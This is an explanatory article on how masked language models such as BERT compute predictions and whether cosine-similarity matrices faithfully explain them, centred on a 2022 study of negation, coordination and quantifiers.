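# Cosine-similarity matrices as explanations of masked language model predictions

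## Masked word prediction and word vectors

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides of each gap. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. One way to explain why such a model filled a gap with a particular word is to colour the other words in the sentence, called context words, by their cosine similarity to the predicted word. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. Repeating this for each word the model ranks highly gives a similarity matrix, with one row for each of those words and one column for each context word.

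*Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2022) uses cosine-similarity matrices to argue that BERT and two related models often neglect function words, such as *not*, *all* and *or*, when the sentence also contains words with related meanings. Whether a matrix can support that conclusion depends on how the model turns a sentence into a prediction. One of the paper's examples, "A mom is not a [MASK]", is short enough to follow through every step.

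### From words to vectors

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. It replaced 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with random tokens, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. The model then had to predict the original tokens. This training rewards predicting the word the writer used, so it favors true statements only to the extent that writers tend to write them.

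BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. Common words have their own entries, and BERT splits rarer words into pieces. The version that Kalouli and colleagues tested ignores capital letters, so the example becomes *a, mom, is, not, a* and the mask token. BERT also adds a marker at each end of the sequence, for a total of eight tokens.

For each vocabulary entry, the model stores a static embedding, a vector that is the same in every sentence. In base-size BERT, this vector has 768 numbers. The input at each position is the sum of the token's static embedding, a vector for the position, and a vector that marks which of two text segments the token belongs to. The two occurrences of *a* therefore have the same static embedding and differ only in their position vectors. The mask token also has a static embedding, and at this stage the vector in the gap contains no information about *mom* or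 *not*.

Each of the twelve layers that follow computes a new vector for each of the eight tokens. These vectors are contextual, so the vector for *not* in this sentence differs from the vector for *not* in another, and the vector also changes from layer to layer.

### What one layer does

BERT's layers follow the Transformer design, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately.

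In the attention step, the layer multiplies the incoming vector $x_i$ of each token by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ (adding a learned constant to each). The new information for token $i$ is a weighted sum of values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of token $i$'s update that comes from token $j$. As an invented example, suppose the scaled products of the mask token's query with the eight keys are 2 for *mom*, 1 for *not* and 0 for each of the other six tokens. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and six ones, which sum to 16.11. Dividing each by the sum gives *mom* a weight of 0.46, *not* 0.17, and each remaining token, including the mask token,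 0.06.

Each layer of base-size BERT runs twelve such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The layer then concatenates the twelve results and multiplies them by another learned matrix.

A head takes the value vector from *not*, a transformed copy that need not resemble the vector at *not*. The value vector's length also matters, since a large weight on a short one adds little to the head's output. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) stresses that attention weights describe only one component of the layer, which matters for the later comparison between attention and similarity.

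The layer then adds the result of the attention step to the token's incoming vector. This addition is called the residual connection, and it keeps the old vector as part of the new one. A normalisation step then subtracts the mean of the new vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and finally rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts.

The feed-forward step expands each 768-number vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and reduces the result back to 768. A second residual connection and normalisation complete the layer. The feed-forward step processes each position separately, but it can transform information that attention has already brought in from other positions. If the vector in the gap contains information from both *mom* and *not*, this is one place where the combination can have an effect that neither word would have alone. These feed-forward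 steps contain most of an encoder's parameters outside the embedding table.

The twelve layers repeatedly mix information between words. After the first layer, the vector at *not* may already contain information from *mom*, and the second layer passes on that mixture. In the high layers, the vector at *not* no longer represents that word alone.

### From the last vector to a word

After the twelfth layer the model has a contextual vector $h$ at the mask token. The output stage, usually called the prediction head, turns $h$ into a logit for every word in the vocabulary, a raw score that the model later converts into a probability. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, set it out for BERT, the calculation is:

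$$\text{logit}(w) = e_w \cdot g(h) + b_w, \qquad g(h) = \text{LayerNorm}(\text{GELU}(W h + c))$$

$W$ and $c$ are a learned matrix and a learned constant vector, GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, and LayerNorm is the normalisation described above. The vector $e_w$ is the output vector of word $w$, and the bias $b_w$ is a fixed number added to that word's logit. The logit of $w$ is thus the dot product of $e_w$ and a transformed version of the vector in the gap, plus $b_w$. To get probabilities, the model takes the exponential of every logit and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials over the vocabulary.

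In BERT, a word's output vector is its static embedding, the same 768 numbers that the model uses when the word appears in the input. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) write the head this way in *What Are You Token About?*, leaving out the bias. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists shared input and output embeddings as BERT's default.

In this formula, only $h$ depends on the sentence. The head has no separate input for *mom* or *not*, so replacing the twelfth-layer vectors at every other position with random numbers would not change the prediction in the gap. Context words affect the prediction only through what the attention steps add to this one vector as it passes through the layers. Any explanation of why the model chose a word must therefore include how $h$ was computed.

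The choice between two candidate words takes an even simpler form. The difference between the logits of *mother* and *lawyer* is

$$(e_{\text{mother}} - e_{\text{lawyer}}) \cdot g(h) + b_{\text{mother}} - b_{\text{lawyer}}$$

and the exponential of this number is the ratio of their probabilities. If *not* is to make *mother* less likely relative to *lawyer*, it has to move $g(h)$ along the direction that separates their two output vectors. A change in $h$ that leaves this product alone makes no difference to the choice, however large the change may be.

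Each logit includes two constants that depend on the word but not on the sentence. One is the bias $b_w$. The other is the dot product of $e_w$ with a fixed vector that the normalisation inside $g$ adds as its last step. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the effect of removing each constant by running BERT on 5,000 sequences of web text. Without the fixed vector, BERT gave rare words more probability and common words less. In the base-size model, the divergence between its average predictions and the word frequencies of its training corpus rose from 0.20 to 0.39 without the fixed vector, and to 0.23 without $b_w$. A common word can therefore rank highly partly because it is common, and colouring the context words cannot show this effect.

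### The models in question, and newer ones

Kalouli and colleagues tested the base-size versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are all old models. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been trained too little, so RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design and improves the training. ALBERT is a smaller relative that uses the same parameters in every layer. Its static embeddings and contextual vectors also differ in length (*ALBERT*, 2019), so they can't be compared directly without a learned conversion.

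Masked prediction is still used in 2026. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens of text, compared with 512 for BERT. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens (*A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, 2026). Its design is now the usual basis for encoders in single languages, and *MoganBert-TR* (2026) notes that mmBERT extends it to more than 1,800 languages. Lac and Wu (2026), in *NeoMME*, present an encoder for text and images that still scores words with its input embeddings. Masked diffusion language models, such as the LLaDA series, generate whole passages by starting from fully masked text and uncovering it in steps (*LLaDA MoE v2*, 2026). Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, call this family the leading alternative to models that generate text one token at a time.

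### Cosine similarity and the dot product

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$, the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling $v$ to $(8, 6)$ doubles the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.96.

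The logit uses the dot product, so it depends on the length of a word's output vector, which cosine similarity ignores. Suppose the transformed vector $g(h)$ is $(3, 4)$, and two words with equal biases have the output vectors $(4, 3)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The second vector points in the same direction as $g(h)$, so its cosine similarity is 1, but its dot product with $g(h)$ is only 5. The first has a lower cosine similarity, 0.96, but a dot product of 24. The model would make the first word about 180 million times as probable as the second, since $e^{24-5} \approx 1.8 \times 10^8$. These numbers are exaggerated, but the two measures can rank words differently whenever the words' output vectors differ in length.

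Cosine similarity also differs from the model's dot products in which vectors it compares. The output formula takes the dot product of a word's static embedding and a transformed vector from the gap. The attention step takes the dot product of a query and a key, each computed with its own learned matrix. BERT never computes the cosine similarity between the contextual vectors at two positions. Researchers calculate it afterwards. It can still be informative, but its connection to the prediction needs an argument.

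### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how a model reached its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

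Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They also prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than require complete faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies.

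Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map over a sentence as a claim about which words mattered more to the model's decision, which one can test, for instance, by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. Such maps also tend to assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Negation is hard to fit to this assumption. In "A mom is not a [MASK]", the effect *not* should have on the prediction depends entirely on *mom*, and a row of separately coloured cells cannot show a joint effect.

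A similarity matrix becomes a claim of this kind only when someone reads it as an explanation. The matrix itself shows only which vectors are alike. For example, it shows whether the contextual vector at *not* points in nearly the same direction as the vector of the predicted word *mother*.

The vector $h$ might differ reliably between negated and plain sentences. Researchers can check this by training a probe, a small classifier, on vectors from a model they leave unchanged. But the prediction head may not use the information that a probe can detect.

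A faithful explanation of why the model predicted *mother* has to show accurately how much each context word influenced the prediction. To measure the influence of *not*, one has to intervene, by removing the word or blocking what it contributes to the other vectors, and measure how much the logit of *mother* changes. *Not* could have a large influence through value vectors that are very different from the vector at *not*, and a context word could closely resemble the predicted word while contributing almost nothing to $h$.

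## How a similarity matrix for a predicted word is built

Kalouli and colleagues build one similarity matrix for each masked sentence. They run the sentence through a model, using the standard Hugging Face copies of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and keep the ten words it ranks highest for the gap. They also save the contextual vector of every word in the sentence. Each cell of the matrix is the cosine similarity between one predicted word and one context word:

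$$M_{kj} = \cos(p_k, c_j)$$

Here $p_k$ is the vector of the $k$-th predicted word and $c_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th context word. "A mom is not a [MASK]" has five context words, so its matrix has ten rows and five columns.

### Layer, word pieces and display

The vectors come from layer 11, the second to last. Kalouli and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that BERT's higher layers mostly capture meaning, but that the last layer's vectors are less suitable because it is so close to the model's final classification task. However, *LMFingerprints* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2022), a study by three of the same researchers and two others, describes the findings on where BERT captures meaning as contradictory.

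BERT's architecture is another reason to choose layer 11, though Kalouli and colleagues do not mention it. The attention step in layer 12 reads layer 11's vectors, so these are the last vectors at *mom* and *not* that can affect the gap. This argument holds only if the vectors come from the run that made the prediction.

When BERT splits a context word into pieces, Kalouli and colleagues average the pieces' vectors into one vector for the word. Predicted words don't need this step, since BERT fills each mask with a single vocabulary entry.

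A web interface draws the result in rows, each of which starts with a horizontal bar for the prediction's probability, then has one coloured rectangle per word of the sentence, and ends with the predicted word. Darker rectangles mean higher similarity. For contrasting pairs, such as "All insects have [MASK]" and "No insect has [MASK]", the interface puts one matrix under the other and prints in red any word that appears in both lists of predictions. It also uses red for words that the researchers had marked in advance as logically wrong for the sentence. Users can switch the rectangles from cosine similarity to average attention weight.

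### Which vector stands for the predicted word

Each context word has a layer-11 vector because it is in the sentence. The predicted word, *mother*, is not in the sentence, so the model never computed a separate layer-11 vector for it. Kalouli and colleagues refer only to "the embedding vector of the predicted word", which could mean at least three different vectors.

One option is the word's static embedding, which BERT also uses as the output vector $e_w$. The logit formula multiplies this embedding with $g(h)$, whereas the matrix would compare it with the layer-11 vectors at *mom* and *not*. In ALBERT, the static embedding and the layer-11 vectors have different lengths, so one would have to be converted before they could be compared.

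Another is the layer-11 contextual vector at the mask token. It is the most closely connected to the prediction, since layer 12 turns it into $h$, but it is the same for all ten predictions, so all ten rows of the matrix would have identical colours.

The remaining option is to replace the mask with the predicted word and run the model again. For *mother*, the input becomes "A mom is not a mother", and $p_k$ is the layer-11 vector at the last word. Ten predictions need ten more runs. The context vectors also change with the inserted word, so the vector at *not* in "A mom is not a mother" differs from the vector at *not* in "A mom is not a lawyer". A researcher must therefore choose whether to take the context vectors from the new run or the original masked run. Either way, the model computes the inserted word's vector only after it has made its prediction.

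The rows of the published matrices differ between predictions, so they cannot have been computed from the vector at the mask token, which all the predictions share. For "All insects have [MASK]" in BERT, the cell for *all* is white beside predictions that name body parts but coloured beside *nothing*, *died* and *eaten*.

The paper's wording suggests that the predicted word was put back into the sentence before its vector was extracted. Kalouli and colleagues extract vectors for "all words of each sentence" and compare the predicted word with "each other word", as if it were one of the words in the sentence. They also compute attention from the predicted word to the others, which requires a position in the input that a static embedding lacks. They show matrices for ALBERT, whose static embeddings and contextual vectors differ in length, without mentioning any conversion between the two. This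 evidence is not conclusive, because they could have taken the attention weights from the mask position and the similarities from somewhere else.

Later descriptions do not specify the vector either. *WEC-Explainer* (2023), by Sevastjanova and El-Assady, describes the same matrix without this detail. The abstract of Sevastjanova's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Visual Investigation of Word Embedding Contextualizations in Large Language Models* (2025), summarises the work on function words and also omits it. Kalouli and colleagues released their datasets and the interface, but the paper's publication record lists no code. The reinserted word remains the most likely reading, but it is not confirmed.

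*Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) uses a fourth option, which it calls context-0 embeddings. These are the vectors BERT produces when given a single word between its start and end markers. Like a static embedding, a context-0 embedding is the same whatever sentence the word was predicted for, but it has passed through the model's layers.

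The choice of vector can change whether a model looks biased. Sevastjanova and colleagues examined a version of BERT with a small added module that other researchers had trained to reduce gender bias. In the context-0 embeddings, words became more similar to female pronouns than to male ones, even the names of countries. But in contextual vectors averaged over real sentences, the module had removed the gender information. Sevastjanova and colleagues attribute the apparent bias to the context-0 embeddings.

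In *Lost in Context?*, Wang and Zhang (2022) measured how similar a word's last-layer vectors are across sentences that use it in the same sense. In BERT, the average cosine similarity was 0.67 when the word was visible and 0.64 when a mask token replaced it, compared with 0.47 for randomly chosen words. The context alone was therefore enough to make the vectors nearly as similar as when the word was visible. But Wang and Zhang compared masked positions only with other masked positions, so their result does not show that the vector at the mask could replace the vector of the reinserted word in a matrix.

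### A small worked example

This example uses the sentence "A stepmom is not a [MASK]" and assumes that BERT splits *stepmom* into the pieces *step* and *mom*. All the vectors are invented and have two numbers instead of 768. The predicted words are *mother*, with the vector (1, 0), and *lawyer*, with (0, 1). At layer 11, *step* has the vector (2, 4), *mom* has (6, 2), *is* has (1, 1), and *not* has (3, 4). For simplicity, both rows use the same context vectors, and the matrix leaves out the two articles.

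The average of (2, 4) and (6, 2) is (4, 3), which has length 5. Its dot product with the vector of *mother* is 4, so the cosine similarity of *mother* and *stepmom* is 4/5, or 0.80. The same calculation for the other cells gives this matrix:

| Probability | stepmom | is | not | Predicted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.60 | mother |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 | lawyer |

The probabilities are invented too, and the cosine similarities are not used to compute them. In colour, the row for *mother* would be darkest at *stepmom* and palest at *not*, and the row for *lawyer* would be the reverse. These colours would not establish that the model predicted *mother* because of *stepmom* and paid little attention to *not*, though a reader could easily conclude this.

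The matrix depends on which layer the vectors come from. Suppose that at layer 6 the vector at *not* is (4, 3) and the others are the same as before. The cell for *mother* and *not* rises to 0.80 and the cell for *lawyer* and *not* falls to 0.60, so *not* no longer looks neglected in the first row, even though the model and its prediction haven't changed.

In a real model, every vector changes between layers, and some of the changes are systematic. Sevastjanova and colleagues found in *LMFingerprints* that the nearest neighbours of very common words, most of them function words, are words with a similar grammatical role in the lower layers, but in the upper layers are words that contribute to the meaning of the surrounding sentence. A low-layer matrix may therefore mainly show whether *not* and the predicted word are the same kind of word, while a high-layer matrix also reflects how much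 the sentence has influenced each word's vector. Sevastjanova and El-Assady report that the vectors of words in the same sentence become more similar in BERT's upper layers, so a matrix of contextual vectors should tend to darken from layer to layer.

Wang and Zhang use only the vector of a word's first piece instead of averaging all its pieces. In the example, *stepmom* therefore gets the vector of *step*, (2, 4). Its cosine similarity is 0.45 to *mother* and 0.89 to *lawyer*, so *stepmom* now looks much closer to *lawyer*.

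With averaging, the result depends on whether the vectors or the similarities are averaged. Averaging the vectors for the pieces of *stepmom* gives a similarity of 0.80 with *mother*. Computing the cosine similarity of *mother* to each piece first gives 0.45 and 0.95, which average to 0.70. The results differ because a longer vector has more influence on the direction of the average vector, and the vector for the piece *mom* is the longer of the two. None of this affects words that BERT keeps whole, such as *mom* and *not* in the original sentence.

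**The colour scale.** The cell for *mother* and *not* has a value of 0.60, so it is medium grey on a scale from white at 0 to black at 1. If the scale instead runs from the lowest value in the matrix to the highest, that cell is white, the cells at 0.80 are black, and those at 0.71 are about halfway between. A reader could then easily mistake white for no similarity, when it only marks the lowest value in the matrix.

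Kalouli and colleagues present the similarities as colours, without numbers. They read the white cells for *all* as showing no cosine similarity to the predicted body parts. They also note that RoBERTa and ALBERT generally produce darker matrices than BERT. This suggests that the three models share a colour scale, since scaling each matrix separately would tend to hide such a difference. They do not state the value at which the scale begins.

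If the colour scale begins at zero, the white cells are surprising. Wang and Zhang's figure of 0.47 for random words in BERT suggests that contextual vectors rarely have a cosine similarity near zero, although it is for the last layer and a version that keeps capital letters. Values near zero would be easier to explain if the predicted word's vector were its static embedding, which has not been through the layers that make contextual vectors alike. In that case, the white cells are some evidence against the vector having come from reinserting the predicted word.

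A common scale also makes it harder to compare models. Wang and Zhang report an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between random words in RoBERTa, so a cell of 0.80 would be unremarkable in a RoBERTa matrix but high in a BERT one. Part of this difference comes from rogue dimensions, a few vector coordinates with extreme values.

### Related displays

Several other tools colour a grid according to the similarity of BERT's vectors, but the grids answer different questions. Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics*, introduced a tool called LMExplorer, which includes a plot with one column per word and one row per layer. Each cell shows the word's self-similarity, a measure they took from earlier work by Kawin Ethayarajh. For a word $w$ that occurs $n$ times in a corpus, its self-similarity at layer $\ell$ is the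 average cosine similarity over all pairs of its occurrences:

$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(w_i^{\ell}, w_j^{\ell})$$

If *not* occurs in three sentences and the three pairs of its vectors have cosine similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its self-similarity is their mean, 0.6. A low score means the word's vector depends strongly on the sentence, which these researchers call high contextualisation. They applied the measure to 800 sentences, mostly from news text, and confirmed Ethayarajh's finding that self-similarity falls in BERT's higher layers. The plot shows how a word's vectors vary across a corpus and involves no masked word or prediction.

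*LMFingerprints* adds more scores of this kind and applies them to six models. Some compare a word with its nearest neighbours in the corpus, and others with a baseline, such as its context-0 embedding. One of the scores, intra-sentence similarity, is the average cosine similarity between a word and the other words in its sentence. If a matrix represents the predicted word by its reinserted vector and takes the context vectors from the same run, the average of that word's row is its intra-sentence similarity. In the worked example, this would be 0.70 for *mother*, leaving out the articles.

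The two studies interpret high cosine similarity differently. In *LMFingerprints*, it means that a word's vector has become specific to its sentence. Kalouli and colleagues take high similarity to all the context words as a sign that the model used the whole context when it predicted the word. Their interpretation needs further evidence because it is about how the model chose the word, not just about the vector of a word already in the sentence.

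*WEC-Explainer* is a general framework for studying contextual vectors. The similarity matrix is one of its three applications, along with the layer scores and a display for comparing groups of words. Sevastjanova and El-Assady are more cautious in this paper about what the matrix can do, and describe using similarity to judge the quality of a prediction as a direction for future research.

LMExplorer's main display, unlike its grid, reduces each layer's vectors to points on a plane and links each word's points from one layer to the next. Reducing 768 numbers to two distorts some distances, so *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) also shows measures of projection quality and links to each word's nearest neighbours. A similarity matrix avoids this distortion because it uses the full vectors.

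Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, build a matrix from a different part of BERT. They take the output of a single attention head for each token, the weighted sum of values $z_i$ from the attention formula, and compute the dot product for every pair of tokens:

$$S_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$$

Halevi and colleagues use texts of 128 tokens, so each matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns. Each text has 144 matrices, one for every head in every layer. Both the rows and the columns stand for tokens of the text, and no row belongs to a predicted word. Halevi and colleagues do not divide the scores by the vectors' lengths, so long vectors can also raise a score.

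They found that heads specialise. In the last layer (layer 11, counting from zero), one head gave high scores to repeated occurrences of the same word anywhere in the text, while the other heads favoured tokens closer together. High scores across the layer's heads also tended to fall within a sentence.

A high score in such a matrix means that the head produced similar outputs for two tokens, not that either token drew information from the other. Two tokens that attend almost entirely to the same full stop will receive almost the same output from the head, even if the attention weight between them is close to zero. This is realistic, since Halevi and colleagues found that attention in the last layers concentrates on punctuation that separates sentences or clauses.

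### Explaining a similarity score

A separate body of research tries to explain the similarity itself. A search engine, for instance, may rank a document highly because its vector is similar to the query's, and a user may want to know why the two are similar. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for this problem. Some of them produce a grid of coloured cells with words along both sides, which is easy to confuse with a similarity matrix for a predicted word.

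One approach trains the vectors so that separate parts correspond to separate aspects of meaning. In the survey's example, "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have a similarity of 0.76. The breakdown of this score shows that the shared concepts raise it and the difference in number lowers it.

ColBERT, a search method, instead compares the tokens of a query and a passage individually. For each query token, it finds the highest dot product with any passage token, then adds up these maxima. The worked example can be scored this way if its two rows are query tokens, its three columns are passage tokens, and all the vectors have length 1, so that cosine similarities equal dot products. The score would then be the sum of just two cells, 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60. Lowering the cell for *mother* and *stepmom* from 0.80 to 0.75 would lower the score by 0.05.

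Attribution methods start from a finished similarity score and divide it among pairs of input tokens. They use pairs because the score depends on how the two texts interact and generally cannot be split into separate contributions from each text. One such method, integrated Jacobians, has an exact version in which the matrix cells add up to the score, but it requires some retraining of the model.

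In these methods, the cells either make up the score or come from a procedure designed to divide it. The cells of a similarity matrix for a predicted word have no such relation to the word's logit. The row for *mother* does not add up to the score that BERT gave *mother*, and changing a cell has no defined effect on that score.

Opitz and colleagues also warn that matching the vectors of two tokens is not the same as matching the tokens, because each vector contains information from the rest of its text. A dark cell in the column labelled *not* may therefore partly reflect the predicted word's similarity to information from *mom*.

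## What similarity matrices suggested about negation, coordination and quantifiers

Other researchers had already observed that masked language models often fill a gap with the same word whether or not the sentence contains *not*. Kalouli and colleagues built their matrices to explain this failure. They first counted wrong predictions on two new sets of sentences, then looked for the reasons in the matrices. The counts do not depend on the matrices, so they hold even if Kalouli and colleagues misinterpreted the colours.

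### An earlier test of negation

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) made the failure widely known. Kassner and Schütze took factual statements with a gap, such as "Birds can [MASK]", and negated them by hand, producing 42,867 negated sentences. They assumed that a correct answer to the original sentence cannot also be correct for the negated one, so a model that understood negation would not give the same word for both.

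BERT often predicted the same word for a statement and its negation. The base-size model's top word was the same for an average of 52% and 59% of pairs in the two largest groups of facts, and for 35% of pairs of common-sense facts. The larger model completed both "A beagle is a type of [MASK]" and "A beagle is not a type of [MASK]" with *dog*. It also gave *fly* a higher log probability after "Birds cannot" (−0.3) than after "Birds can" (−0.5). If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are about 74% and 61%. BERT's prediction did change for some pairs, such as "Lexus is not owned by [MASK]", where it switched from *Toyota* to *Ferrari*.

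A low overlap is not always a good sign. For dates of birth, base-size BERT repeated its top word in only 0.1% of pairs, but the models' answers were often nonsense, and sentences of the form "X was not born in 1950" are rare in text.

Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly choose words that co-occur with the subject, such as *religious* with *Quran*, and ignore the negation. They also trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It got 90% of its training sentences right but only 20% of new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it got all the new ones right. BERT's architecture can therefore handle negation, at least in a very simple language, but the model did not learn to do so by filling gaps.

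### Two sets of test sentences

Kalouli and colleagues extended the test to other function words. Sevastjanova and colleagues (2021) had found that BERT has trouble with words that are partly function words and partly content words, including quantifiers such as *all* and *some*.

The first dataset has 1,272 pairs of sentences that differ in a function word. Of these, 534 test negation ("A guitar has [MASK]" and "A guitar does not have [MASK]", or sentences that differ only in *with* and *without*), 500 test *and* against *or*, and 238 test quantifiers. Kalouli and colleagues call the pairs inconsistent because filling both gaps with the same word should produce two sentences that cannot both be true, or at least cannot both be appropriate. Any word that a model predicts for both sentences therefore counts against the model.

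For quantifiers, the reasoning comes from set theory. Let $P$ be the set of shoes and $Q$ the set of things that have whatever the gap names. The three quantifiers then require:

$$\text{all}: P \subseteq Q \qquad \text{no}: P \cap Q = \varnothing \qquad \text{some}: P \cap Q \neq \varnothing \ \text{and}\ P \not\subseteq Q$$

If there are any shoes, no $Q$ can satisfy two of these conditions at once. The second half of the condition for *some* goes beyond the word's literal meaning. Listeners usually take "some shoes have laces" to mean that some do and some don't, and the dataset uses this stronger reading.

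The pairs with *and* and *or* rely on the linguist James Hurford's observation that "A or B" sounds wrong when one entails the other. "Joe is a dolphin and an animal" is acceptable, but "Joe is a dolphin or an animal" is odd, since every dolphin is an animal. So *animal* should appear only after *and*.

The second dataset has 2,780 single sentences, each with a list of forbidden words that would make it false or odd. For example, *Germany* is forbidden in "John was born in Berlin or in [MASK]", and *wings* is forbidden in "A bird flies without [MASK]". This allows a more direct test, because each prediction can be judged on its own. Of the sentences, 2,470 test coordination, 187 test negation with *not* and 123 test negation with *without*. Kalouli and colleagues found no way to write such sentences for quantifiers, because even *all* rarely makes a completion logically impossible.

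Both designs penalise some reasonable answers. The model has no information about Maria and processes "Maria is a mother with a [MASK]" and "Maria is a mother without a [MASK]" separately, so *job* is a sensible answer to both. *Orphan* would fit after both "Joe is a dolphin and an" and "Joe is a dolphin or an" without breaking Hurford's rule. The objection is weaker for "A guitar has [MASK]", where facts about guitars determine the answer.

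The forbidden words have a similar problem. For "A mom is not a [MASK]", the list has twelve words, including *mother*, *woman*, *grandmother* and *bride*. Kalouli and colleagues read the sentence as a claim about every mom, which makes "A mom is not a grandmother" false because some moms are grandmothers. On that reading *lawyer* should also be on the list, since some moms are lawyers, but it isn't. On a looser reading, the sentence means only that being a mom does not make someone a grandmother, so *grandmother* is a correct answer, though *mother* and *woman* are still wrong.

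Kalouli and colleagues acknowledge that forbidden words can occur in real sentences, for example in figurative language, and that a painter may not paint. They argue that literal, typical statements should be more common in the training text, so a forbidden word still should not be among the most likely predictions. *Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022) makes a more basic objection to using isolated sentences. People rarely write that birds cannot breastfeed, although it is true, but they do write "birds cannot fly", for instance about ostriches, in a quiz or as a sarcastic reply. A model that learned from such text may predict *fly* because an isolated sentence gives it no context to rule these uses out.

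### What the models predicted

The percentage of inconsistent pairs for which a model's top word was the same in both sentences was:

| Pairs | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 46 | 42 | 38 |
| Coordination | 50 | 61 | 40 |
| Quantifiers | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Average of the three | 41 | 43 | 34 |

Kalouli and colleagues also give figures for the top ten words, which average 48% for BERT, 51% for ALBERT and 45% for RoBERTa. It is unclear how they counted these. If one shared word among the ten were enough, the figures should be far higher than for the top word alone, but BERT's figure for negation rises only from 46% to 47%. The numbers better fit an average share of words in common. This uncertainty doesn't affect the figures for the top word, because both ways of counting give the same result there.

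Quantifiers look easiest, but this may be partly due to grammar. "All cooks [MASK]" needs a plural verb and "No cook [MASK]" a singular one, so a model can change its answer from *cook* to *cooks* just by matching the verb to the noun, without using the quantifiers' meanings. Coordination may look harder than it is. In the published samples, the gap follows *an*, which allows only words that begin with a vowel sound. This makes it more likely that a model ranks the same word first for both sentences in a pair.

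In the second dataset, the percentages of sentences with a forbidden word in first place and anywhere in the top ten were:

| Sentences | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation with *not* | 41 / 60 | 14 / 60 | 48 / 71 |
| Negation with *without* | 51 / 73 | 38 / 66 | 21 / 42 |
| Coordination | 32 / 87 | 6 / 47 | 27 / 82 |
| Average of the three | 41 / 73 | 19 / 58 | 32 / 65 |

The last row gives each kind of sentence equal weight, although coordination makes up 89% of the dataset. With every sentence weighted equally instead, BERT's top ten contained a forbidden word for about 85% of sentences, ALBERT's for 49% and RoBERTa's for 79%. The top-ten measure is also strict, since a single forbidden word in tenth place counts as a failure even if its probability is tiny.

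On coordination, ALBERT had the worst result of the three models on one dataset and by far the best on the other. It repeated its top word in 61% of the pairs, but put a forbidden word first in only 6% of the sentences. Kalouli and colleagues noticed that ALBERT gives similar answers whatever the sentence is about, for example to "All cars have an [MASK]" and "All buildings have an [MASK]". Such a model will often repeat its top word, and it will seldom predict *Greece* after *Athens*, because that requires information about Athens. A low rate of forbidden words is therefore weak evidence that a model understands *or*.

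Kalouli and colleagues found that an extra space between two words could change RoBERTa's predictions, so small differences between models may depend on how the sentences are formatted.

### Does a wrong answer mean the model ignored the function word?

Kalouli and colleagues conclude from the overlaps that the models neither learn nor take into account what the function words do. The counts establish that all three models often give high ranks to words that make the sentence false or odd, but not why. The top word changed in most of the pairs, and where it stayed the same, the function word could still have lowered its score.

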